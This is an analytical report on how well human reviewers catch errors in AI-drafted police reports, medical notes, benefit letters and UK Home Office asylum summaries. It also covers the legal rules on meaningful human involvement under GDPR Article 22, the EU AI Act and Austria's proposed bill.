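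The teachers did not have to search for anything, so the experiment measures their willingness to overrule a mark, which good citations would not change. In the earlier six-section example, leaving some noticed errors uncorrected did more damage than any other change.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept harsh marks from an AI because they see it as competent. Their evidence is weak, because teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own mark, and in both scenarios they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The label had a clear effect among teachers under 51 and among those who felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are too uncertain to help an agency choose its reviewers.

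A draft that awards too little money is like the mark of 5 for work worth 8. Officials might accept such a draft slightly more often because a machine wrote it. But a teacher can settle for a 6 or 7, whereas an official who sees that the son's payslip covers two months has no reason to award half of the missing benefit. Errors in calculations and dates should therefore be easier to overrule than errors in assessing, for example, how severely an illness limits someone's ability to work.

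Goulas and colleagues also note that time pressure and fatigue could push real reviewers either towards accepting the machine's answer or towards trusting their own.

### Police supervisors as second reviewers

In many offices, a team leader checks decisions after the official has finished them. Similarly, in police forces, a supervisor approves an officer's report or sends it back. Some American forces now use Draft One, an Axon tool that drafts reports from body camera transcripts.

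Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors to judge 80 police reports without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors had an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports and gave 354 ratings in all. Officers had written 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Ian Adams, the criminologist who co-wrote the study, describes the effect as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet the supervisors approved about 22% of reports with or without AI, so any doubts they had about accuracy did not lead them to send back more of the AI-assisted ones. This is some evidence against the ACLU's conclusion that experienced police managers are not fooled by AI writing.

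The finding on accuracy (p = 0.038) is fragile because the supervisors rated six qualities. If the ratings were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, which Adams et al. also treat as significant (p = 0.031), but that calculation assumes the ratings are independent. A supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once.

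The equal approval rates are uncertain too. If the ratings were spread evenly, only about 90 of them concerned AI-assisted reports, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many of its statements were wrong.

Axon ran its own blind study with 24 experts. Its *Draft One* overview says AI-assisted reports scored better on terminology and coherence and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but the qualities it lists do not include accuracy.

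In an earlier randomised trial, *No Man's Hand* (2024), Draft One did not help officers write faster. Adams told RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* that about half of the officers still believed it had saved them time. The doctors who trusted faulty drafts and the caseworkers who misjudged their chatbot made a similar mistake. An agency that surveys its officials about a drafting tool will learn whether they like it, but not whether they catch its mistakes.

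The police study is mainly a warning to benefits offices about adding a second signature. A team leader who reads only the finished letter can judge whether it seems sound. But the letter that wrongly refused housing benefit to the mother and son would seem sound, because the €1,800 error shows only in the payslip.

### What a draft leaves out

Police reports also show how a tool's source material can cause omissions. A transcript contains what people said, but not that a witness was sweating or kept looking around. Adams argues that a language model cannot produce a complete police report because the officer's own perceptions are part of the record. The report will lack those perceptions unless the officer adds them.

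The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as somewhat less complete, a difference that could be due to chance, but approved them just as often. They may have sensed that something was missing but been unable to say what. A benefits tool has the same weakness. If an applicant explained a gap in her employment at the counter and nobody wrote it down, the draft will not mention it, and a reviewer who was not there cannot learn of it from the file.

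In the experiment with patient messages, two of the four faulty drafts lacked a warning that the patient needed urgent care. Only five of the 20 doctors corrected the reply about the child with ketoacidosis. But at least 13 doctors also missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled medicine, so the experiment does not show that omissions are much harder to catch than false statements. This agrees with the earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, in which doctors caught both kinds of error about equally often.

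The audit in Seoul found six omissions and one invention in the 50 drafts. To see whether the omissions mattered, the researchers looked at the 36 notes that the six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of them, the doctor had left out the same item. Song and colleagues infer that the missing items were minor.

The other 15 notes did include the item, so the doctors who wrote them had thought it worth recording. The audit did not check whether these doctors put it back when they edited the draft. Their edited notes were generally closer in wording to the AI draft (overlap score 0.83) than to the notes they had written themselves (0.69). This suggests that many of them accepted the draft's choice of what to include, although one of the six doctors produced edited notes that were about as close to his or her own version as to the draft.

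Editing can also create omissions. Three other emergency doctors rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

By shortening the drafts, the doctors made them slightly less complete and slightly less correct, though the raters often disagreed about correctness. Losing a detail to keep a discharge note short may be reasonable, but a detail cut from a refusal could be the one the applicant needs for an appeal.

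In these experiments, how well reviewers knew the case seems to matter at least as much as the type of error. Doctors in Seoul who had just written up a patient noticed a splint that never existed, while doctors working through a series of strangers' messages missed both a misspelled medicine and a medical emergency. An official who reads the file before the draft is closer to the doctors in Seoul, but loses much of the time the draft was meant to save.

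### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments used error rates far higher than an agency would accept. In the experiment with patient messages, 22% of the drafts were faulty. The worst chatbot in the SNAP experiment was wrong on 47% of questions. A good drafting tool at the end of 2026 might make a serious mistake in one letter out of fifty.

Reviewers may read less carefully when errors are that rare. In experiments where people search X-ray images of luggage, they miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors in their study became less alert because most of the drafts were sound. They could not test this, since every doctor reviewed the same mixture of good and faulty drafts.

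Gosciak and colleagues varied how common errors were. They divided the 45 questions into three blocks of 15 and compared blocks with five to eight wrong suggestions to blocks with at most one. Caseworkers were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when wrong suggestions were rare.

This result is mildly reassuring, but the test was weak. Only 32 caseworkers had a chatbot that was wrong once or twice in the test, so together they saw at most 64 wrong suggestions. At 37 seconds a question, the test also lasted only about half an hour, and the caseworkers apparently did not learn which suggestions had been wrong. An official who has used a reliable tool for a year has had far more time to become complacent.

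The results also differ from the prediction of Lijo's model, in which reviewers check less as the tool improves and just as many errors get through. In the SNAP experiment, a better chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy from 57% to 76%. But the caseworkers were not supposed to look anything up, so they had little checking to cut back on. The prediction could still hold for officials who can choose whether to open the file.

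Reviewers have caught rare errors in other studies. The splint was the only invented detail in 50 drafts, and five of six doctors removed it. In Los Angeles, about 7% of the Default Assistant's recommendations were wrong, and the law students caught most of them. Both groups did better than the doctors who reviewed patient messages, where errors were much more common. The tasks differ too much to show that rarity doesn't make errors harder to catch, but the results suggest that other conditions, such as having quotations from the file next to each question, can matter more than rarity.

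To test reliably whether reviewers who catch 80% of common errors catch only 60% of rare ones, researchers would need about 80 errors of each kind. Finding 80 errors takes about 400 reviews if one draft in five is wrong, but 4,000 if one in fifty is. At eight minutes per draft, 4,000 reviews would take more than 500 hours. Few research teams can pay officials for that long, but a large benefits office may review that many drafts in an ordinary month.

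## What agencies report from daily use

Agencies handle far more cases than any research team, so their records could in principle show things that small experiments cannot. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry that decides asylum claims, is a good example because it published an evaluation of its AI pilots, and members of Parliament, campaigners and an official inspector have since obtained further figures.

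### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

An asylum caseworker has to read the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and look up conditions in the applicant's country. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers typed questions by finding and summarising passages from the Home Office's notes on each country.

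Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, produced the summaries. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, so the failure rates below are weak evidence of what a tool built today could do.

Both tools supply material for the earliest parts of the decision, the facts and the evidence, but neither writes the decision itself. Every later part depends on the facts and the evidence.

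Some caseworkers have used AI tools that were not approved for their work. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by Britain's independent borders inspector, found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. In the inspectorate's survey of 252 decision-makers in July 2025, 38 said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones in interviews or decisions. Records from the approved tools would not include that work.

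### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares staff who had each tool with staff who did not:

| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
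| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The Home Office chose the offices because they were available and does not report randomly assigning staff to the groups. Staff logged their own cases, so the reported time savings depend on the accuracy of their records.

Technical specialists, who check and advise on casework, read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The pilot therefore tested how caseworkers worked with summaries that the specialists had already approved.

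Six of the 26 users who replied to the survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Another 34 users in the first phase did not reply. Twenty of the 26 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information.

The summaries had no source citations because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said the lack of citations cancelled most of the time saving. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage it was based on, whereas citations made this search unnecessary in the Los Angeles trial. The policy search tool did give references, and users said the information and references were sufficient for 82% of queries.

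The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions, because reviewers passed a similar share of sampled decisions in both groups. It does not give the sample sizes. Even if the reviewers had scored every case logged in the summary pilot, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

The evaluation's evidence on over-reliance is even weaker. In 11 interviews, no user felt that the summary had influenced a decision. But the caseworkers in the SNAP experiment could barely tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one, so people's impressions are a poor guide to whether a tool has influenced them.

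### From checking every summary to checking a few

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool from July 2025. The summary tool followed on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, an MP had asked about the error rates of the department's asylum tools, and a week before the launch the minister replied with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris cited caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and plans for evaluation and feedback. He did not mention checking each summary before use, a safeguard that had removed 9% of summaries in the pilot.

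Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' letters, written answers and replies to freedom of information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from the department's replies that another 139 summaries passed, which leaves 19 without a stated result. A summary goes to a second review if it fails or a specialist flags it. Of 56 summaries at that stage, 30 failed again.

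If all 45 failures went to the second review, the second reviewers must have overturned at least 15 of them. Specialists evidently disagree about what makes a summary unacceptable. Counting only the 30 that failed twice gives a failure rate of 15%, which is still above the pilot's 9%.

Open Rights Group says the Home Office checked 0.3% of summaries. The department has not disclosed how many it produced, so the group estimated about 70,000 from the number of cases the department handles in four months. That estimate may be too high because the tool had been running for only about three months by the end of July, and fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for a first decision in November 2025.

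A random sample of 203 summaries gives a reasonable estimate of the failure rate whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000, so the percentage sampled matters less than it seems to. But the sample doesn't catch errors in the other summaries. With 7,000 summaries and a failure rate of 22%, caseworkers would have received about 1,500 bad ones that nobody had checked.

The policy search tool now gets even less scrutiny. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from the immigration law network EIN.

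### What counted as a failure

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. In a reply that Illingworth quotes, the Home Office said a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning that its facts do not match the interview closely enough.

Relevance, another of the five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A low relevance score does not make a summary fail, but a specialist could still decide that a summary without the main reason for the claim is no use for orientation. Illingworth's conclusion that an omission cannot make a summary fail therefore goes slightly too far. However, the rule leaves omissions to the specialist's judgement, while false statements have a score and a cut-off.

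The pilot used a different standard, since specialists removed summaries for missing information as well as for inaccuracy. The rise from 9% to 22% could therefore reflect worse summaries, stricter specialists or a different definition. If specialists now keep summaries with omissions that they would have removed under the pilot's standard, the comparison understates how much the summaries have deteriorated.

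An average can also hide large differences between groups of applicants. Open Rights Group objected in *Automating the hostile environment* that nobody outside the department knows how the pilot's errors were spread across nationalities, languages or more complex cases. Transcripts of interviews conducted through an interpreter may well be harder to summarise. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test the others.

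### The defence that caseworkers decide

Ministers answer these criticisms mainly by saying that the tool cannot decide a claim. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide. A caseworker who does this will find any passage in the transcript that a bad summary omitted or contradicted.

Illingworth sees a conflict between this rule and the promised savings, because the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript. Those 23 minutes were a 32% saving, so staff must have taken about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. The saving does not prove that anyone skipped pages, because a person can still read 50 pages in 49 minutes, and someone who already knows the outline of a story reads it faster.

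It does suggest that the summary changes how people read. A caseworker who reads faster because they already know from the summary what the claim is about will tend to look for the points it mentions. If the summary leaves out a second arrest, the caseworker has no cue to slow down at the page that records it. Reading the transcript afterwards may not undo the effect of a false statement in the summary either, since people who actively reviewed an AI-written police report were only partly protected against its errors.

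Many caseworkers have some protection against errors in a summary because they heard the story themselves. In the inspectorate's survey, 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who conducts the interview also makes the decision. The doctors in Seoul who noticed the invented splint were in a similar position, as they had already written up their patients by hand. A caseworker who takes over a colleague's interview has no memory of it and gains the most from a summary, so the tool is likely to save the most time where its errors are hardest to notice.

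The department's quality checkers assess whether the decision-maker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. They can see from a decision letter that it mentions the transcript, but not whether the caseworker took a fact from page 31 or from the summary, so the checks do not show whether caseworkers follow the rule.

It is also unclear how much time the tools save in practice. Open Rights Group calculated that the average number of first decisions a month had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, the mix of cases and the size of the queue also affect output, so these figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, but they also do not support the claim that the time saved in a small pilot has sped up the system.

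### A section that the applicant cannot correct

Applicants can correct the record of their interview but, as Illingworth points out, cannot see the summary. The Home Office does not tell them that one exists. Norris told Parliament that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

In an invented case, an applicant tells her interviewer that soldiers detained her in 2019 and again in 2021, and that she fled a week after the second time. The summary mentions only 2019. The error can spread in the same way as the wrong income in the housing refusal:

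transcript → summary → facts found → credibility → outcome

The caseworker sees a woman who stayed in her country for two years after her arrest, doubts that she was afraid, and refuses the claim. Each step follows sensibly from the one before.

If the refusal letter says she left two years after her only arrest, she will recognise the mistake, as Kémy Adé did with the control circuits, but she will probably blame the caseworker or the interpreter. If the letter says only that her account of her fear is not credible, she may assume the caseworker knew about the second arrest and did not believe her, and her lawyer would then argue about the wrong point.

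If she sends in a correction to the transcript after the software has produced the summary, it may not help her, because the summary won't include the correction unless someone runs the tool again. A drafting system that tracks dependent sections would mark the summary as out of date, but a summary outside the decision document is easy to leave out of that tracking.

If the department showed applicants the summary, they could check it against what they know happened, and they have good reason to read it closely. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, denying them the chance to correct it may breach data protection law. Sharing the summary would take time and lead to some disputes over wording. But an applicant can spot a missing arrest in a two-page summary within minutes, while a specialist has to read the whole transcript to find it.

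### The pressure on reviewers

The defence that caseworkers make the decisions holds only if they have time to make them properly. In the inspectorate's survey, 86% of respondents disagreed that their targets were at the right level. 84% said senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Senior managers told the inspectors that both mattered equally, but Tuckett found that the department had strengthened targets and incentives for output and done little comparable for quality.

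The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, the same month the policy search tool reached every unit. Tuckett does not connect the two events, but they illustrate a general risk. If an agency raises quotas to match the time a tool saves, its officials have no more time to check the tool's output than they previously had to read the file. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, each minute of checking becomes harder to justify as the queue grows, and a higher quota would have the same effect on a caseworker.

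Staff turnover makes this worse. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. Many reviewers will therefore leave before learning which kinds of claim the tool summarises badly. In 2023 the department also recruited more than 800 people without testing them for the skills the role requires, including analysing evidence.

Short interviews can also leave gaps in the source material, and even a perfect summary cannot include an answer that the interviewer cut short. The Home Office introduced a two-hour format in 2023, and inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. The department replied that a more flexible model had allowed up to three hours since November 2024.

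The dispute over veterans' claims in the United States is similar. The VA employees' complaints about an automated tool and the official's assurance that a trained employee decides every disability claim can both be true, because an employee who relies on wrong information from the tool still decides the claim. The official's assurance therefore does not address the complaints. To settle the dispute, the department would have to compare a sample of the tool's output with the underlying files and publish the result.

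### What edit logs can and cannot show

An agency can count how often reviewers change AI drafts if its software stores both the draft and the final text. Hospitals have done this with replies to patients. In the live pilots covered by the scoping review of patient messaging, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used.

These rates show that the drafts were seldom ready to send, which matters to a hospital paying for the software. They do not show what was wrong with the drafts, because adding a greeting and correcting a dose both count as edits. They also leave out the drafts that clinicians rejected, which were probably the worst ones.

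The simulation with 20 primary care doctors showed that a high edit rate can occur alongside poor checking. A low rate is also ambiguous, because unchanged drafts, like those in Colorado, may be good or unread.

If the correction record states the kind of change, the agency can at least count only corrections of real errors. Suppose that a draft has at most one error, that a share e of drafts contain one, and that reviewers catch a share s of the errors. Then

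share of drafts corrected = e × s

share of drafts with an escaped error = e × (1 − s) = share corrected × (1 − s) / s

The log gives the share corrected but not s. If reviewers correct an error in 4% of drafts, the number of escaped errors could be small or very large:

| Errors that reviewers catch | Drafts with an error before review | Drafts with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1% |
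| 50% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% |

Trends are also hard to interpret. A falling correction rate can mean that drafts have improved or that reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors, and a manager can't tell which from the log. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors and correct 4% of decisions, which leaves errors in another 1%. A year later, the correction rate is 2%. If the drafts have improved and reviewers still catch 80% of errors, escaped errors have fallen to 0.5% of decisions. If the drafts are as bad as before and reviewers now catch only 40%, escaped errors have risen to 3%.

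Some comparisons within the log are more useful. If an office distributes cases at random and one official corrects errors in 6% of drafts while another corrects errors in 1%, the second is probably missing errors in at least about 5% of drafts, provided the first official's corrections are right and both have handled enough cases. Approval times can also reveal the worst reviewing, because an official can't compare six sections with a file in ten seconds. The log can show that officials rewrite the reasons far more often than the facts, although this may only mean that weak reasoning is easier to notice than a wrong figure.

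### Why escaped errors rarely reach the statistics

Staff reports are the easiest way to learn about mistakes, and the Home Office set up an inbox for them. According to Illingworth, it received seven reports about summaries in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 2,000 summaries in that time, a failure rate of 22% would mean about 440 bad ones. Caseworkers can report only the errors they notice, and when they are under pressure to meet a target, they have little reason to report a summary they have already worked around.

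Routine quality checks find more, but they are too coarse to isolate a tool's effect. The Home Office aims to sample 2% of asylum decisions. The inspectors counted 3,040 sampled decisions in the main adult units in the 12 months to October 2025. Of these, 54% were satisfactory, 40% had significant or serious errors but probably the right outcome, and 6% were probably wrong or had a serious failing in an area such as safeguarding.

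Suppose an AI tool raised that 6% to 7%, or one more seriously flawed decision in every hundred. To detect the change reliably, the department would have to sample about 9,500 decisions before introducing the tool and as many afterwards. At the current rate, each sample would take more than three years to collect, and by then the department would have changed the model, the guidance and most of its staff.

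The checks are not very dependable. The Home Office put the share of satisfactory decisions at 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers reviewed the work of the technical specialists who do the checking and found only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory. Some units did not carry out this second check.

Labels can hide errors that the checkers find. The inspectors noted a plan to rename the middle group "correct decisions with errors". On the figures above, the department could then describe 94% of its decisions as correct in some form, even if its caseworkers' decisions had not improved.

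Appeals are the other main source. They involve an independent judge and an applicant who knows the facts, but they come late and cover only refusals that people contest. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24, and the growing backlog delays the results further. After the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it could not send its decision-making units data on the outcomes of their appeals, a problem it expected to fix by the end of 2025.

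Even with that data, an appeal would seldom expose a faulty summary. The tribunal rules on the decision, and an applicant who doesn't know about the summary cannot argue that it caused the mistake. A Home Office unit reviews some refusals before the hearing, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 were withdrawn because the decision was wrong or partly flawed. To learn whether AI contributed to such errors, the department would have to store each summary with the decision and compare the summary with the transcript whenever a refusal is withdrawn or overturned.

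Wrong decisions in the applicant's favour are even less visible, because nobody who receives asylum appeals against it. In August and September 2025, the department's own casework team examined 47 grants and judged that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. The team found these only by rereading finished files that nobody had complained about. This was a single small exercise, and Tuckett does not link the weak grants to AI.

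## What the law asks of the human reviewer

The Home Office tells its critics that a caseworker decides every asylum claim. This is also a legal argument, because data protection law in Britain and the EU puts special limits on decisions that software makes alone. Those limits do not apply if a person made the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a person must do for the decision to count as theirs.

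### When a person has made the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing benefit does. The article has exceptions, including one for automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

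Regulators do not read "solely" literally, which would let an authority escape the rule by having someone click a button. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the British regulator's guidance, a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it. The EU and British regulators both expect reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation alongside all other relevant information.

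The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank makes the final decision. A court could treat an AI draft the same way if officials nearly always adopt the outcome the model proposes.

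That step is far from certain. SCHUFA was a separate company, and the court was concerned that borrowers would otherwise have nobody who could explain the score to them. That problem does not arise when an authority drafts and decides its own cases. The ruling is even harder to apply to a summary, because a summary proposes no outcome for the official to follow.

Neither court set a minimum time for review or a minimum share of outputs that reviewers must change. The test also applies to the decision as a whole, so an official who carefully checks five sections of the housing refusal but approves the section on household income without reading it has probably done enough to take the decision outside Article 22, even though the income determined the result.

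The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider reform, but this does not change the law.

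Britain has already replaced its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

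The Act relaxes the limits on most automated decisions, allowing them if the authority informs the person, lets them comment and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, religion and political opinions. Asylum interviews contain a lot of such data, so the Home Office would face the stricter limits if a court found that its caseworkers were not meaningfully involved.

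### What the AI Act requires of the tool

While Article 22 concerns how an authority reaches a decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret and override its output. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems.

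The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and examining asylum claims. It does not include building permits, so a tool that drafts planning reports could fall outside Article 14 even if it recommends refusals.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office that introduces a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

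Developers also lack detailed technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A developer who splits a draft into sections might treat each part as a separate system and claim this exemption for a model that only extracts the facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would largely prevent this. The law firm Gowling WLG reads them to mean that breaking a system into modules does not avoid high-risk status. According to another firm, Cuatrecasas, the exemptions do not apply if the modules' joint output materially influences a decision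 about an individual.

A third firm, Freshfields, notes that genuinely separable components may stay outside the high-risk classification if they do only procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Software that sorts incoming post might qualify. A model that extracts the son's wages from a payslip probably would not, since the calculation, the outcome and the reasons all depend on that figure.

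### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

All these rules rest on the assumption that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Green tested that assumption by collecting 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and comparing them with research on how people use such tools. In the survey, which first circulated in 2021, Green set out the objection that later writers have had to answer.

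| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Token involvement satisfies the wording, and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses |
| Stress that officials have discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

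As evidence, Green cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made a different mistake by regularly overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools look safe. An agency can defend a tool by pointing to the official who signs, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

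Much of this evidence concerns predictions and matches, which are harder to check than a draft. A benefits official can check a draft against a payslip, but no document shows a judge whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. In the Los Angeles trial, law students with quotations beside each question caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, although reviewers in several other experiments did much worse. Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight is therefore too broad when applied to statements that a reviewer can check against a document. The complaint about missing evidence still holds, since neither Article 22 nor Article 14 sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

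The AI Act was only a proposal when Green wrote. Its final text tries to address over-reliance by naming automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it misplaces the duty. The Act makes developers responsible for enabling awareness, which they can do by displaying a warning. But much of the bias comes from the tool's design and the setting in which people use it, and developers cannot control parts of that setting, such as a caseworker's weekly target.

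Another article of the Act partly fills this gap by requiring the authority using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty could matter a great deal if "support" includes enough time to read the file, but the Act does not specify whether it does.

Other lawyers accept that reviewers are fallible and want agencies to test each tool with the officials who will use it. The Colorado trial researchers reached a similar conclusion. Green's proposal is close to this but also includes a public vote of approval.

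### Austria's proposal to do without a reviewer

If human review is often a formality, a government could stop requiring it. In March 2026, Austria's government introduced a bill that would let authorities issue binding decisions without anyone checking each one. The bill would amend the country's general code of administrative procedure, which covers matters from building permits to social assistance unless a special law applies. Parliament was due to debate the bill in autumn and winter.

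The bill's four safeguards are traceability, a test phase, the ability to intervene and continuing checks. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works considers these ordinary IT management. Austrian courts have long required an official to keep "decisive influence" over an automated decision for it to count as an act of the state. They developed that test for rule-based programs, whose decisions an official could influence by setting the rules. The organisation says nobody has a workable account of how the test applies to a language model.

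Its other main criticism is that the bill lets the highest authority responsible for each subject decide by regulation what to automate. That authority may be a minister, a state government or one of about 2,092 municipalities. The bill does not exclude asylum or social assistance. People would have two weeks to challenge an automated decision, while the authority could revoke it on its own initiative for up to two months.

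epicenter.works also cites error rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal AI. Those figures match tests of products from 2024 and are weak evidence about a system that Austria might introduce in 2027. The objections about scope and deadlines do not depend on them. A program that calculates housing benefit from verified income is also a very different proposition from a model that assesses whether someone's fear of persecution is credible, and the bill treats both alike.

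Since 2017, Germany's administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement.

Open automation has one advantage for the person affected, who knows that software decided the case and can ask for a human to look at it. When a reviewer approves a draft unread, the person receives a letter signed by an official and has little chance of finding out that the reviewer didn't read it.

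### Whose reasons are they?

An official who reviews a draft properly still signs reasons that a model wrote. Lawyers disagree about whether this satisfies the duty to give reasons.

Some argue that an official who examines the reasons in an AI-drafted decision and agrees with them makes them their own, much as a judge adopts a clerk's draft. The person affected and the courts can compare those reasons with the file and the statute, whoever wrote them. On this view, how the model produced the text explains only why the decision came sooner. The argument depends on real review, because the reasons in a draft that nobody examined do not reveal what determined the outcome.

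Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue the opposing case in *Generative AI, explainability, and score-based natural language processing in benefits administration*. They imagine software that scores benefit claims by comparing their wording with that of past successful claims, and a chatbot that then writes an opinion justifying the score. They call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs" because the text fits the outcome without showing what led to it. Someone refused a benefit would spend their appeal attacking a reason that played no part in the refusal. This objection would still apply if chatbots became more accurate.

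Pasquale and Malgieri object mainly to one machine explaining another. They are less worried by a chatbot that suggests wording for a decision a judge fully understands. Defenders of adoption agree with them that unread reasons are worthless. The two sides disagree mainly about the official who starts from the draft and so loses the chance to rethink the case while writing the reasons.

The dispute looks different when officials approve a draft section by section. The table applies both views to the housing refusal.

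| What the official does | Adoption after review | Reasons must state the true grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each section against the file and the law, then the whole letter | Satisfied | Satisfied, because the calculation decides the outcome and the reasons report it |
| Approves all six sections unread | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Decides to refuse, then has the model find reasons and checks them | Probably satisfied | Not satisfied unless the official had already settled on those grounds |
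| Corrects the income but regenerates only the reasons, so the refusal stays | Not satisfied, because nobody has reconsidered the outcome | Not satisfied, because the new reasons defend a result that rested on the old income |
| Approves the facts while a colleague approves the rest | Doubtful, unless one of them takes responsibility for the whole | Doubtful for the same reason |

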